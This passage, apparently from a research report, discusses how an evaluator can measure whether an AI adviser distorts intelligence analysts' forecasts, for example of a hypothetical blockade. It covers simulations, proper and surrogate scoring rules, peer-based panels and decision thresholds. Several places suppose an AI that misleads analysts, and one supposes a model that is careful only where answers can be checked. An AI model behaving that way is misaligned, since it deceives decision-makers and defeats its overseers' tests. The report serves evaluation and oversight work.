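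Even a perfect conditional forecast does not show what sanctions cause, because governments tend to impose them in the worst crises. Suppose half of all crises are severe, and sanctions cut the risk of a blockade in these from 60 per cent to 40 per cent. The other half are mild, and sanctions cut the risk from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. If governments impose sanctions in 90 per cent of severe crises and 10 per cent of mild ones, a blockade will follow 36.5 per cent of crises with sanctions and 15 per cent of those without. An AI that learned from this record could make accurate conditional forecasts, and ministers might wrongly conclude from them that sanctions provoke blockades.

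To measure the effect directly, an evaluator would have to run the same crisis twice. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the US intelligence agencies' research body, set up a programme on forecasting what would have happened if circumstances had been different. According to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, the lessons that agencies draw from failures often rest on such counterfactual forecasts, but there had been little research on their accuracy. Because nobody can rerun history, IARPA tested methods by having hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations. DARPA, the US military's research agency, used simulated societies to test social science. *Does big data serve policy?* (Graziul, Belikov and colleagues, 2022) describes how teams of scientists had to discover the hidden causes at work in four such societies,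 predict their future and recommend policies.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes a similar test for AI that uses Freeciv, a strategy game about rival civilisations. A model reads a report on the game at turn 60 and forecasts what will happen by later turns. The researchers can also copy the saved game, change one thing, such as a civilisation's form of government, and continue play from there, so the counterfactual question also has a known outcome. They propose running the same starting position many times with different random events to measure how often each outcome occurs.

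An evaluator would not need 180 questions if they knew how often an outcome occurs. Suppose they run a simulated crisis 1,000 times without sanctions and 1,000 times with them, and a blockade follows in 400 of the runs without sanctions and 100 of the runs with them. The risk of a blockade is then 40 per cent without sanctions and 10 per cent with them, each accurate to within about three points. If an AI moved an analyst's estimate of the risk without sanctions from 30 to 60 per cent, the evaluator can tell from this one question that the AI doubled the analyst's error from ten points to 20.

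An evaluator who has no simulator can write a file about an imaginary state and decide the correct answer in advance. This works for hidden facts, such as whether the state's leaders have already signed an order. It works less well for forecasts, because the outcome the evaluator chooses is only one of many that could have followed.

A simulation gives the right answer only for the simulated world. Lee and colleagues warn that their game has fixed rules and computer opponents that do not adapt as people would. When language models play the leaders, they may also choose differently from real leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play 21 simulated nuclear crises, and none ever chose accommodation or withdrawal. In such a world, an analyst who expected state A to give way would always be wrong, even if real leaders often give way. Payne argues that such simulations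 are useful only if researchers calibrate them against how people are known to reason.

### Whether the results carry over

Lee and colleagues compared 30 models' scores in the game with their scores on real-world forecasting questions. The rank correlation was 0.43, so models that did well in one tended to do well in the other, with many exceptions. Paleka and colleagues, who studied testing with past events, also found little evidence that skill on current forecasting benchmarks generalises. Both findings are about a model's own accuracy, and its influence on people may carry over even less reliably from one setting to another. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, got different results in public policy, finance and health.

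An evaluator can test for this with several kinds of question. Suppose an AI raises analysts' error rate by 12 percentage points on disputed claims, 10 on invented crises and 11 on near-term events. It would be surprising if it did no harm to their judgments about the blockade. If the changes were instead 20, 0 and −5 points, the average would be 5, but it would provide very little evidence about the AI's effect on those judgments.

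Any question with a known answer differs from a strategic judgment about the future because somebody has already found evidence that settles it. A participant who doubts a claim about masks can ask the AI for the study, but there is no study of what A's leaders will decide next year. An AI arguing for a false conclusion may therefore persuade more people about the blockade than about COVID-19. However, analysts who have spent years on state A may be harder to persuade, because they know far more about it than most people know about masks.

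Training may widen the gap, because a developer can easily penalise a model for misleading people about questions with known answers but has no such check on its advice about the blockade. If a model misleads analysts on settled questions, an agency has good reason to distrust it on open ones, but a model that passes the test may have learned to be careful only where somebody can check the answer.

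## Scoring judgments against other judges

When no outcome will ever settle a question, an evaluator can score answers against other people's judgments instead. Suppose 12 specialists who have never used the AI put the risk of a blockade at about 40 per cent. An analyst who says 45 per cent after a day with the AI is closer to their estimate than one who says 60. The specialists' judgment is a surrogate outcome, an imperfect substitute for the true one, so the evaluator has to allow for their mistakes.

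### Why honest reports earn the best scores

All the methods build on proper scoring rules such as the Brier score, which reward forecasters for reporting what they believe. Some sensible-looking rules do not. Suppose an agency penalised analysts by the plain distance between their forecast and the outcome. An analyst who believes the risk is 60 per cent would expect a penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 for saying so, but only 0.40 for saying 100 per cent. The rule rewards exaggeration. The Brier score squares the distance, which removes the problem. If p is the probability the analyst believes and q the one they report, the expected score is:

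p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The analyst can't change the last term, and the term before it is zero only when q equals p, so the analyst does best by reporting honestly.

If p is instead the true probability, then by the same equation the difference between two groups' average Brier scores shows which group was closer to the truth. A good substitute for the outcome has to preserve that difference.

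Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty if the forecaster has only some chance of ever receiving the score. An agency that will learn the answer to one question in 20 could therefore use such a rule, provided that analysts cannot guess which question it will be. Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Markets*, collected forecasts of whether thousands of published social science claims would hold up if the research were repeated. Other teams planned to repeat only about 250 of the studies. Forecasters might have guessed which claims would go unchecked and neglected them, so the project also used surrogate scoring, which can score every forecast.

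### Correcting for a judge who is sometimes wrong

Suppose an outside specialist on A's navy answers yes or no to whether a blockade will come. Let e1 be the chance that the specialist says no when a blockade does come, and e0 the chance that the specialist says yes when none comes.

Treating these verdicts as outcomes would distort the scores. If the true risk is 10 per cent, e1 is 0.1, and e0 is 0.2, then the specialist says yes 27 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2). An analyst would get a better average score by saying 27 per cent than by giving the correct 10 per cent.

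Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, remove this distortion. Let S(yes) and S(no) be the Brier scores the analyst's forecast would earn if the truth were yes or no. The evaluator needs two replacement scores, R(yes) for when the specialist says yes and R(no) for when the specialist says no, which average out to the correct score whatever the truth is:

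(1 − e1) R(yes) + e1 R(no) = S(yes)

e0 R(yes) + (1 − e0) R(no) = S(no)

To solve for R(yes), multiply the upper equation by (1 − e0) and the lower one by e1, then subtract. R(no) drops out. Solving for R(no) in a similar way gives the full rule:

R(yes) = [(1 − e0) S(yes) − e1 S(no)] ÷ (1 − e0 − e1)

R(no) = [(1 − e1) S(no) − e0 S(yes)] ÷ (1 − e0 − e1)

Take a forecast of 70 per cent, with e0 = 0.2 and e1 = 0.1. Its Brier score is 0.09 if the truth is yes and 0.49 if it is no. The replacement scores are:

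R(yes) = (0.8 × 0.09 − 0.1 × 0.49) ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.033

R(no) = (0.9 × 0.49 − 0.2 × 0.09) ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.604

If the truth is yes, the specialist says yes 90 per cent of the time, so the average score is 0.9 × 0.033 + 0.1 × 0.604 = 0.09, which is the true score. If the truth is no, the specialist says yes 20 per cent of the time, and the average is 0.2 × 0.033 + 0.8 × 0.604 = 0.49, again the true score. The score on a single question means little and can be negative.

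The rule assumes that, among questions with the same true answer, the specialist's mistakes are unrelated to the analyst's forecasts. The specialist's answers must also carry some information about the truth. If the error rates e0 and e1 add up to 1, the specialist says yes equally often whatever the truth is, and the formula divides by zero.

Correcting for mistakes also adds noise. Detecting a ten-point error takes about 660 questions with real outcomes and about 1,370 with this specialist. With a weaker specialist, whose e0 is 0.4 and e1 is 0.3, it takes about 8,300.

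### Estimating the error rates

An evaluator rarely knows e0 and e1 in advance, but can estimate them from how often the members of a panel agree. In Liu and Chen's method, three people answer each of many questions separately. If b is the share of questions whose true answer is yes, and the panel members have the same error rates, then:

share of yes answers from one member = b(1 − e1) + (1 − b)e0

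share of questions on which two members both say yes = b(1 − e1)² + (1 − b)e0²

share on which all three say yes = b(1 − e1)³ + (1 − b)e0³

Suppose these shares are 41, 27.1 and 22.4 per cent. They fit a case where the true answer is yes for about 30 per cent of the questions, with e1 near 0.1 and e0 near 0.2. They fit equally well if the true answer is yes for about 70 per cent of the questions and the panel is usually wrong. To choose between these solutions, the evaluator needs outside evidence on whether yes is the right answer more or less than half of the time. For questions about dramatic events such as blockades, it is usually less.

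Liu and Chen tried this on seven sets of human answers about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. In one set of art prices, the true error rates were 0.13 and 0.61 and the estimates were 0.13 and 0.57. For skin lesions the estimates were much too low, at 0.13 and 0.29 when the true rates were 0.29 and 0.43. None of the 14 estimates was higher than the true rate. This would be expected if people tended to make the same mistakes, because the method treats agreement as a sign of accuracy.

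Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, tested whether such scores could find the best forecasters without knowing any outcomes. They used 14 sets of human forecasts and averaged only the forecasts of the people with the highest scores. With surrogate scoring, the average Brier score was about 0.11, compared with 0.145 for the average of everyone's forecasts. (The paper's own figures are twice as large because it uses a different version of the Brier score.) The method did less well where the majority was often wrong. On one set of 90 questions, where the majority was right only 62 per cent of the time, the selected forecasters scored 0.26, which was worse than everyone's average and slightly worse than answering 50 per cent to every question.

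### Scoring against a panel's average

Panel members can also give probabilities, and proxy scoring treats their average as if it were the outcome. The score is (q − r)², where q is the analyst's forecast and r is the panel's average. If the panel's average is 40 per cent, an analyst who forecasts 60 per cent scores 0.04 and one who forecasts 45 per cent scores 0.0025.

Proxy scoring ranks forecasters correctly if the panel's errors cancel out over many questions and are unrelated to the forecasts being scored. The expected score is then the forecast's squared error plus an amount for the panel's noise that is the same for every forecaster. Proxy scoring needs no error rates, but it doesn't correct for a panel that is biased in one direction. If the true risk is 40 per cent and the panel's average is 50, forecasts of 40 and 60 both score 0.01. One known bias is that averages tend to be too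 close to 50 per cent, so Wang and colleagues describe a version that first moves the panel's average further from 50.

Lehmann reports an experiment by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues in which proxy scoring made forecasts of unlikely events more accurate than just asking for them, and worked about as well as the Brier score. Atanasov and colleagues also found that combining Brier scores on resolved questions with proxy scores on open ones identified skilled forecasters better than their track record alone, especially early on, although in one of two datasets the proxy scores themselves predicted very little. An agency could score its AI the same way, using Brier scores for near-term indicators and proxy scores for the blockade.

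Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring in 2021. The organiser divides forecasters into groups at random, takes each group's median forecast, and rewards a group's members according to how close their median is to another group's. Each group has to predict what another group of thoughtful people will conclude, and the obvious way to do that is to work out the answer. This relies on each group expecting the other to try, and on no wrong answer being easier to agree on than the right one.

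Lehmann reports that Karger and colleagues tested the idea on 1,284 people who each made ten forecasts. Some received no reward for accuracy, some received a proper score, and some earned more by predicting what a team of proven forecasters would say. The people who predicted the team's answers were significantly more accurate than those without a reward and slightly, but not significantly, less accurate than those with a proper score. They also spent as much time and consulted as many sources as the proper-score group. Lehmann notes that comparing people with an expert team made the test closer to proxy scoring than to two equal groups predicting each other.

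In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how many COVID-19 deaths various policies would prevent. Their medians were fairly similar, and both teams estimated large differences between policies. Nobody can check these estimates, just as nobody can check whether sanctions would cut the risk of a blockade from 60 to 10 per cent. The teams may have agreed because both were right, or because both had read the same studies.

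### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a method that can reward minority views. It asks each person two questions: what they believe, and how they think everyone else will answer. Part of the score depends on how accurate the second answer is. The other part rewards beliefs that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

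The predicted share is the geometric average of everyone's predictions. Suppose 40 per cent of analysts call a blockade likely, but the average prediction was 25 per cent. Those who said "likely" score ln(40 ÷ 25) = 0.47, and those who said "unlikely" score ln(60 ÷ 75) = −0.22.

This scoring method encourages honesty because people treat their own view as evidence about what others think. An analyst who finds the reports alarming will expect more colleagues to be alarmed than a calm analyst would, and so will expect "likely" to be more common than the group predicts. The argument holds only if the group is large, its members started with the same beliefs, and each expects the others to answer honestly.

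Lehmann points out that most experiments on the truth serum do not really test it, because researchers simply told participants that honest answers would earn the most. Telling people this does seem to make them more honest. Weaver and Prelec asked people which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones, and in some versions paid them for every name they claimed to know. The extra false claims encouraged by this payment almost disappeared when people were told that honest answers would earn more. In one version the researchers didn't tell people this but showed them their scores as they went along, and false claims still fell during the survey.

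In a study of long-term energy prices, experts who forecast that oil prices in Australia would rise by 11 to 25 per cent would have earned a high score, as would those who forecast a rise of 51 per cent or more. Those who forecast a rise of 26 to 50 per cent would have earned a negative score. No outcome could make the middle forecast worse than both of the others, so Lehmann concludes that the data violated the method's assumptions.

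The truth serum has a more basic weakness as a measure of AI influence. It rewards honesty, but an analyst whom an AI has misled can honestly report a mistaken belief. The truth serum may even reward the analysts whom the AI persuaded. Suppose 30 out of 100 analysts would have called a blockade likely, and the AI persuades another 20 to call it likely. The analysts don't know what the AI told their colleagues, so they predict on average that 35 will say "likely". The 50 who say it each score ln(50 ÷ 35) = 0.36, while those who resisted the AI each score ln(50 ÷ 65) = −0.26.

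### Markets that settle themselves

In an ordinary prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a forecast. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a version that needs no event. Participants arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast the market closes with a fixed probability. If that is 5 per cent, an average of 20 people take part. The last forecast then replaces the outcome, and an earlier participant receives:

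final × ln(own ÷ previous) + (1 − final) × ln[(1 − own) ÷ (1 − previous)]

An analyst who moves the forecast from 30 to 40 per cent earns 0.11 if the market closes at 60 per cent and loses 0.02 if it closes at 30. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody earns anything. The last few participants receive a flat fee because they could otherwise profit by misleading the person who comes last.

The last person has seen everyone else's forecasts, so they should know the most. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being dishonest if the others are honest. The proof assumes that participants start with the same beliefs and that each participant's information is independent of the others', given the true answer.

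They have not tested the design on people, but Lehmann describes two experiments with simpler versions. In one, participants estimated the share of black balls in an urn, and self-resolving markets were as accurate as ordinary ones. But many participants failed the comprehension check and may not have noticed how the markets differed. In the other, with 78 participants, three kinds of self-resolving market did slightly worse than an ordinary one, and on yes-or-no questions all three were no better than chance.

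An AI that many participants consult would break the assumption that they have separate information. Suppose it shows three of them the same report, which should double the odds of a blockade. The forecast should then rise from 30 to 46 per cent. If each of the three believes the report is new information, they will double the odds three times, and the market will pay them for moving the forecast to 77 per cent.

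### A panel the AI has not reached

An evaluator can measure influence without paying people according to these scores. Lehmann, who reviews more than 25 such methods, finds the evidence too weak to recommend any of them yet and notes that asking people directly usually works well. In one experiment, players who earned more when their reports matched soon learned to coordinate on false reports, while players who received a fixed payment were more honest. An agency can pay its analysts as usual and calculate the scores afterwards. It should not tell them in advance that it will compare their judgments with a panel's, or they may start guessing what the panel thinks.

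In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022) used simulations and data from real courses to test whether various scoring methods reflected how well students had graded each other's work. Most of the existing methods did poorly, and those that measured quality best were also very easy to game. Gaming matters less when the analysts have nothing to gain from it, so the evaluator can then choose the method that measures best.

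For the blockade and similar questions, the procedure would be:

1. The evaluator randomly assigns analysts to work with the AI or without it.
2. A separate panel answers the same questions from the original reports. Its members use no AI and do not see the analysts' drafts.
3. The evaluator scores every analyst against the panel.
4. The evaluator compares the average scores of the two groups.

Suppose the best estimate of the risk is 40 per cent, but the evaluator doesn't know this. Analysts working alone say 45 and those with the AI say 60. If the panel says 40, proxy scoring gives 0.0025 to the analysts working alone and 0.04 to those with the AI. The displacement experiment would have shown only that the groups were 15 points apart, whereas the panel's estimate gives some evidence that the AI moved analysts in the wrong direction.

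That verdict depends only on whether the panel's figure is above or below 52.5 per cent, the midpoint between the two groups. A figure of 50 per cent would still favour the analysts who worked alone, and 55 per cent would favour the AI.

### When the panel shares the AI's mistakes

Contamination can reverse the result even when the evaluator knows the panel's error rates exactly. In an example with 100 questions whose true answer is no, the AI is wrong on 20 and persuades its users to put the probability of yes at 70 per cent. On the other 80, the users put it at 20 per cent. Scored against the true answers, their average Brier score is 0.2 × 0.49 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.13.

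Now suppose a panel member says yes to 20 of the 100 questions, so e0 is 0.2, and e1 is 0.1 as before. If the panel member's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, the surrogate scoring rule gives the correct average of 0.13. But if the panel member consulted the same AI and made the same 20 mistakes, the scores are 0.033 on those questions and −0.131 on the rest:

0.2 × 0.033 + 0.8 × (−0.131) ≈ −0.10

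A perfect forecaster, who knew the right answer every time and said 0 per cent, would average exactly zero, so the misled analysts would appear to be better than perfect. The error rates are correct in both cases, and only the independence assumption has failed.

This can happen even if the panel does not use the AI. State A might plant alarming stories in newspapers that both the AI and the panel rely on. If the stories raise the panel's estimate from 40 to 55 per cent, analysts working alone score 0.01 and analysts with the AI score 0.0025, so the AI now appears to help. A panel member might also use a different company's AI with similar training, or read a think tank's report without knowing that an AI had drafted it.

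Forecasters can sometimes reveal what they share. In a method called minimal pivoting, each panel member also predicts the average forecast of the others, and the evaluator calculates:

corrected estimate = 2 × average forecast − average prediction of others' forecasts

If the panel averages 50 per cent but its members expect the others to average 55, the correction subtracts the 5-point difference from the panel's average, giving 45. The idea is that people base their predictions about others mostly on information that everyone has, so the subtraction gives that information less weight. Lehmann reports that corrections of this kind helped most in artificial tasks and reduced errors in basketball forecasts by only about 1 per cent. They also cannot remove a mistake that panel members do not realise they share.

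It is better to keep the panel separate from the start. Its members could come from an allied service with its own sources, and the agency could ask them to record their judgments before they get access to the AI. Once every analyst uses AI all day, suitable panel members will be hard to find, so an agency would have to set some aside.

The evaluator can also check for contamination with questions whose answers are known. Suppose the panel, the analysts with the AI and the analysts who worked alone are each wrong on 20 per cent of them. If errors were independent, the panel and either group of analysts would both be wrong on about 4 per cent. The real overlap will usually be larger because people tend to get the same difficult questions wrong, so the fair comparison is between the two groups of analysts. If the panel shares errors with the analysts who had the AI on 15 per cent of the questions,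 but with those who worked alone on only 7 per cent, it has probably absorbed some of the AI's mistakes.

### Wargames and agreement with people

Wargame studies use a cruder version of this idea. They count how often a model chooses the same action as human players, without correcting for the players' errors. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. They found broad agreement but significant differences in particular actions.

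*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with students on American graduate courses. The students had played four simulations about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. Each group represented a government or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round from a fixed list. The models received the same briefings and lists.

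In the first round, Gemini 3 matched the students' choices 54 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 53 per cent and Grok 4.1 25 per cent. In the second round, agreement ranged from 16 to 33 per cent across all six models. This is roughly what chance would give, since each list had three to six actions and random picks would match 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

The comparison in that round may have been unfair to the models. The students heard and discussed the results of the first round before they chose again, whereas the published prompt required the models to answer both rounds in a single reply. The study also seems to have had only one student group for each role, so it can't show how often two human groups would have agreed. If two such groups matched only half of the time, Gemini's 54 per cent would be as high as anyone could expect.

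Solopova and colleagues say that agreement does not measure the quality of a strategy. The students were not experts, so a model that differed from them may have chosen better. Agreement was slightly higher among the models alone than when the researchers included the human choices, which is a reason not to use a second model as the independent panel.

The study compared models with people but did not measure whether a model changes what people decide. To test influence, an evaluator could have some teams play the blockade crisis with an AI adviser and others without one, while a panel of experts chooses from the same list of actions. If teams without the AI matched the experts on 50 per cent of decisions and teams with it matched them on 35 per cent, the AI would have moved teams away from expert opinion. The evaluator could then examine how severe the teams' actions were, because if the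 experts chose a diplomatic protest, a team that chooses a naval inspection departs from them much less than one that opens fire.

### The correct dissenter

Every method that compares people with their peers can penalise someone for knowing more than those peers. Lehmann describes a game in which two players label a picture and earn a reward if their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx" rather than "Iberian lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

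Suppose the true risk of the blockade is 10 per cent and the panel estimates 50 per cent. An analyst who correctly says 10 gets a proxy score of 0.16, while one who repeats the panel's estimate gets a perfect 0. An AI that had talked an Israeli analyst out of the "conceptzia" in the summer of 1973 would have scored badly against a panel that still believed in it.

Surrogate scoring offers a partial answer, because dissenters can score well on average even if they score badly on particular questions. With e0 = 0.2 and e1 = 0.1, an analyst who says 10 per cent on questions whose true answer is no gets a poor score of 0.92 when the panel member wrongly says yes, but −0.22 when the panel member is right. The average is 0.01, the same score the analyst would get against the true answer.

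This protection disappears when the panel errs mostly on the subject the dissenter understands. Suppose panel members wrongly say yes to 60 per cent of the questions about A's navy, but the evaluator uses their overall error rate of 20 per cent. The dissenter now averages 0.47 on those questions, while an analyst who always says 90 per cent averages 0.35 and looks like the better forecaster. Their true scores are 0.01 and 0.81. Using a separate error rate for each subject would fix this, but the evaluator would need many more questions to estimate those rates.

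The evaluator can also let the panel reconsider. One method in Lehmann's review asks an expert for a prediction, shows the expert another person's report, and rewards that person if the expert's revised prediction is accurate. For the blockade, the evaluator could give the panel the reports that led an analyst to say 10 per cent. If the panel then moves from 50 to 20 per cent, that analyst's score improves from 0.16 to 0.01, and the score of the analyst who stayed at 50 worsens from 0 to 0.09. The panel should see only the original reports, not the AI's argument, because a persuasive AI could otherwise persuade the panel as it persuaded the analyst.

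Random assignment should put about as many individual dissenters in the group with the AI as in the group without it, so they should have little effect on the comparison. But it does not help if the AI finds a report that every specialist has missed, because all its users will then move away from the panel and their scores will fall. This will happen more often with an AI that is more often right where specialists are wrong, so the evaluator should check what the AI showed its users on the questions where they moved furthest from the panel.

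## Weighing a shift when stakes and values are disputed

To judge how much harm an AI did by moving an estimate away from the best one, an evaluator needs to know whether ministers acted differently as a result and what they stood to lose, which the ministers may dispute among themselves.

### When a shift changes a decision

Suppose ministers can prepare for a blockade by stockpiling fuel and rerouting trade. Preparing costs 20, whether or not a blockade follows. If a blockade comes and they haven't prepared, they lose 50. The average loss from waiting is 50 times the probability of a blockade, so preparing is the better choice once that probability exceeds 20 ÷ 50, or 40 per cent. This probability is the ministers' action threshold.

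An AI that moves the estimate from 35 to 45 per cent leads them to prepare instead of wait. An AI that moves it from 70 to 80 per cent changes nothing, because they would have prepared anyway. If 35 per cent was the right estimate, waiting would have cost 0.35 × 50 = 17.5 and preparing costs 20, so the shift to 45 cost them 2.5. With t for the threshold, p for the right probability and L for the loss:

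harm = (t − p) × L = (0.40 − 0.35) × 50 = 2.5

If 45 per cent was right, the same shift saved them 2.5.

Weather forecasters have reasoned this way since the early twentieth century. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* lists thresholds that researchers have worked out for when real users should act on a chance of bad weather, such as 3 per cent for drying raisins and 12.5 per cent for gritting winter roads. An 8 per cent chance is therefore enough to justify covering the raisins but not gritting the roads.

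Some decisions have more than one threshold. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) describes two for doctors. They should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and order a test in between. Ministers might likewise send surveillance flights at 25 per cent and prepare only at 55. The shift from 35 to 45 would then not change what they do, but a shift from 20 to 30 would lead them to send aircraft towards A's coast.

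Ish and colleagues doubt that such calculations suit intelligence work. A false missile warning disrupts a base's routine, while a missed attack kills people, and these harms are not measured in the same units. An evaluator can avoid part of this problem by asking ministers at what probability they would prepare. Ministers who would prepare at 40 per cent have implied that being caught unprepared is two and a half times as bad as having to prepare, and nobody has had to put a price on a life. The harm of the shift is then 5 per cent of the harm of being caught unprepared by a blockade.

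The evaluator should ask ministers how they value the loss before they see anything the AI has written. Suppose an AI leaves the estimated probability of a blockade at 35 per cent but describes the blockade so vividly that ministers come to value the loss at 70. Their threshold for preparing falls to about 29 per cent, so they prepare, but an experiment that tracked only the probability would show no displacement.

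### Who decides and who judges

The defence ministry thinks being unprepared would cost 100, not 50, so its threshold is 20 per cent. If it made the decision, it would prepare at either 35 or 45 per cent, so the shift would not change its choice.

But one ministry may make the decision and another judge the result. Suppose the finance ministry, with its threshold of 40 per cent, decides, and the AI's shift leads it to prepare. The table shows the resulting harm by each ministry's values, for different best estimates of the risk. Negative figures are benefits.

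| Best estimate of the risk | Finance ministry (loss of 50) | Defence ministry (loss of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 10 |
| 35% | 2.5 | −15 |
| 45% | −2.5 | −25 |

If the best estimate is 35 per cent, the AI made the analyst less accurate and left the country 2.5 worse off by the finance ministry's reckoning, or 15 better off by the defence ministry's. More evidence about A's plans would not settle this difference, because the ministries disagree about how bad a blockade would be.

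### Scoring a shift when the parties disagree

Policy researchers speak of deep uncertainty when the people involved in a decision cannot agree on the probabilities, on how events cause one another, or on how to value the outcomes. Researchers at RAND developed robust decision-making for such situations. Analysts test each plan against many sets of assumptions and look for a plan that does tolerably well under most of them. The method is for choosing plans, not for judging an AI's influence, so we apply it to the blockade shift here only as an illustration.

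The simplest approach is to report the harm separately under each party's assumptions. For a best estimate of 35 per cent, that means publishing both 2.5 and −15. Pozniak and Sania similarly recommend that evaluations specify whose objectives they represent and which harms they consider. But two figures may not show which of two AIs is worse, and a developer can quote the more flattering one.

An evaluator could instead count only the shifts that are harmful under everyone's assumptions. In the table, only the 10 per cent row qualifies. Such a finding is hard to dispute, but the rule misses a lot of harm. When the best estimate is between 20 and 40 per cent, the ministries disagree about whether preparing is a mistake, so an AI could wrongly push the finance ministry into preparing every time and the evaluator would count no harm.

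A third option is to compare the largest regret each AI causes. Regret is the cost of the action taken minus the cost of the best action under the same assumptions. The AI that pushes ministers into preparing causes a regret of at most 15, in the top row for the finance ministry. An AI with the opposite tilt lowers the estimate from 45 to 35 per cent and leads the finance ministry to wait. This reverses every sign in the table, so the largest regret is 25. By this measure, the reassuring AI is worse than the alarming one.

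That ordering may be right for a blockade, but it depends heavily on the most extreme party's values. If a third ministry valued the loss at 1,000, the reassuring AI's largest regret would rise to 430, and no other party's values would affect its score. The parties should therefore agree on which assumptions to include before anyone sees the results.

Separate reporting is the safest default of these options because the evaluator can calculate the other scores from the separate results. The largest regret is more useful for deciding which shifts to investigate first.

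### When nobody will name a threshold

If ministers won't say at what probability they would act, an evaluator can calculate the average regret at every possible threshold. A Murphy diagram plots these results, with thresholds on the horizontal axis and average regret on the vertical axis. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) traces such charts to weather research from the 1950s and 1970s.

For the shift from 35 to 45 per cent, when 35 is right, the line stays at zero except between those two figures, where it climbs from 0 to 10 per cent of the loss. The average over all thresholds is only 0.5 per cent of the loss. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) explains that every proper scoring rule is an average of this kind, and that the rules differ in how much weight they give each threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. (It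 is twice the average regret, which here gives 0.01, the usual penalty for a ten-point error.)

Weighting all thresholds equally suits few real groups of users. Richardson notes that low thresholds are probably more common than high ones. In an example Richardson gives, a set of heavy-rain forecasts had a Brier skill score of 0.06, where 1 is perfect, yet the users who benefited most got around 60 per cent of the saving that perfect forecasts would have brought them. Ministers who fear a catastrophe probably have low thresholds too. An AI that lowers a correct estimate of the risk from 6 to 2 per cent adds only 0.0016 to the average Brier score, but it would stop ministers with a threshold of 3 per cent from acting.

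Murphy diagrams for real forecasts require known outcomes, so an evaluator would use test questions that have answers and plot one line for analysts working alone and another for analysts with the AI. If the AI line is higher at every threshold, the AI made forecasts worse under any proper scoring rule, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains. If the lines cross, the AI helps ministers who act at some thresholds and harms those who act at others.

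The lines usually cross. *Elicitability and Identifiability of Systemic Risk Measures* (2019) describes uniform dominance as rare. It also cites a proof that if two forecasters use what they know perfectly, the one who knows strictly more does better under every such rule. So an AI that only added information would help analysts at every threshold, if they used that information perfectly.

### Scales built for mass audiences

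*The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020), a severity ranking from research on online propaganda, sorts influence operations into six categories by how far they spread. These operations are partly or wholly covert efforts to sway public debate or decisions. A Category One operation stays within one community on one platform. Categories Two and Three cover wider spread on social media, Category Four means mainstream media repeat the message, and Category Five means a celebrity or politician does. An operation reaches Category Six if it triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or if it calls for violence.

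Nimmo designed the scale because raw audience figures are misleading. As many as 126 million American Facebook users could have seen posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency, but that figure doesn't measure how many changed their minds. Outsiders also rarely know what an operation was meant to achieve. In May 2016 the agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston, which attracted fewer than a dozen protesters and about 60 counter-protesters. Nobody was hurt, and Nimmo cannot tell whether the organisers were pleased with the turnout or disappointed that the rallies stayed calm.

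On Nimmo's scale, a slanted draft on the blockade would be in Category One as long as five ministers were its only readers. If they ordered preparations, it would move straight to Category Six, without passing through the stages at which researchers usually notice an operation. The scale also relies on data that outsiders can observe from the moment of posting, and classified drafts aren't posted publicly. A high category is not evidence of manipulation, because honest advice that ministers followed would also reach Category Six. Nimmo says that the scale approximates potential rather than actual impact, and that researchers can use it on official government communications as well as covert campaigns.

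*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) accepts the Breakout Scale for operations that need to go viral but finds it limited for others. It cites an operation Anthropic reported in April 2025, in which fake social media personas promoted political narratives for clients. Anthropic said such cases called for new measures centred on building relationships and joining communities. The paper's proposed framework takes account of both, as well as individual conversations between people and AI and information inherent to the models. An analyst's day with an AI is an individual conversation, and a trained habit of adding ten points to every threat arguably counts as information inherent to the model.

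*Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) treats audience reach as one of seven dimensions of severity, along with the sensitivity of the target, persistence and the likely effects on behaviour. It also separates severity from confidence, so weak evidence of an operation against a critical institution can still justify urgent monitoring. By the same reasoning, an evaluator who is only 30 per cent sure that a model exaggerates threats should monitor it closely if it drafts text for ministers, but can do so less closely if it writes the staff newsletter.

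Reassuring findings from studies of reach may not apply to ministers. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* used engagement figures to conclude that AI-enabled operations still have limited success in reaching genuine audiences, but a draft for five ministers does not need a large audience. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that only nine of 86 papers on generative AI claimed to measure actual impact. Those nine tested whether people could recognise AI-generated content, how confident they were in doing so, and whether the content affected their memory, but not whether it affected their decisions.

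### Judging an AI by the next step

Tracing an AI's effect all the way to national security would require knowing how the world would have changed if ministers had chosen differently. Ish and colleagues therefore judge an AI by how well it supports the next step in intelligence work. They distinguish four functions:

- **Collection support** helps to decide where to point cameras and fly drones.
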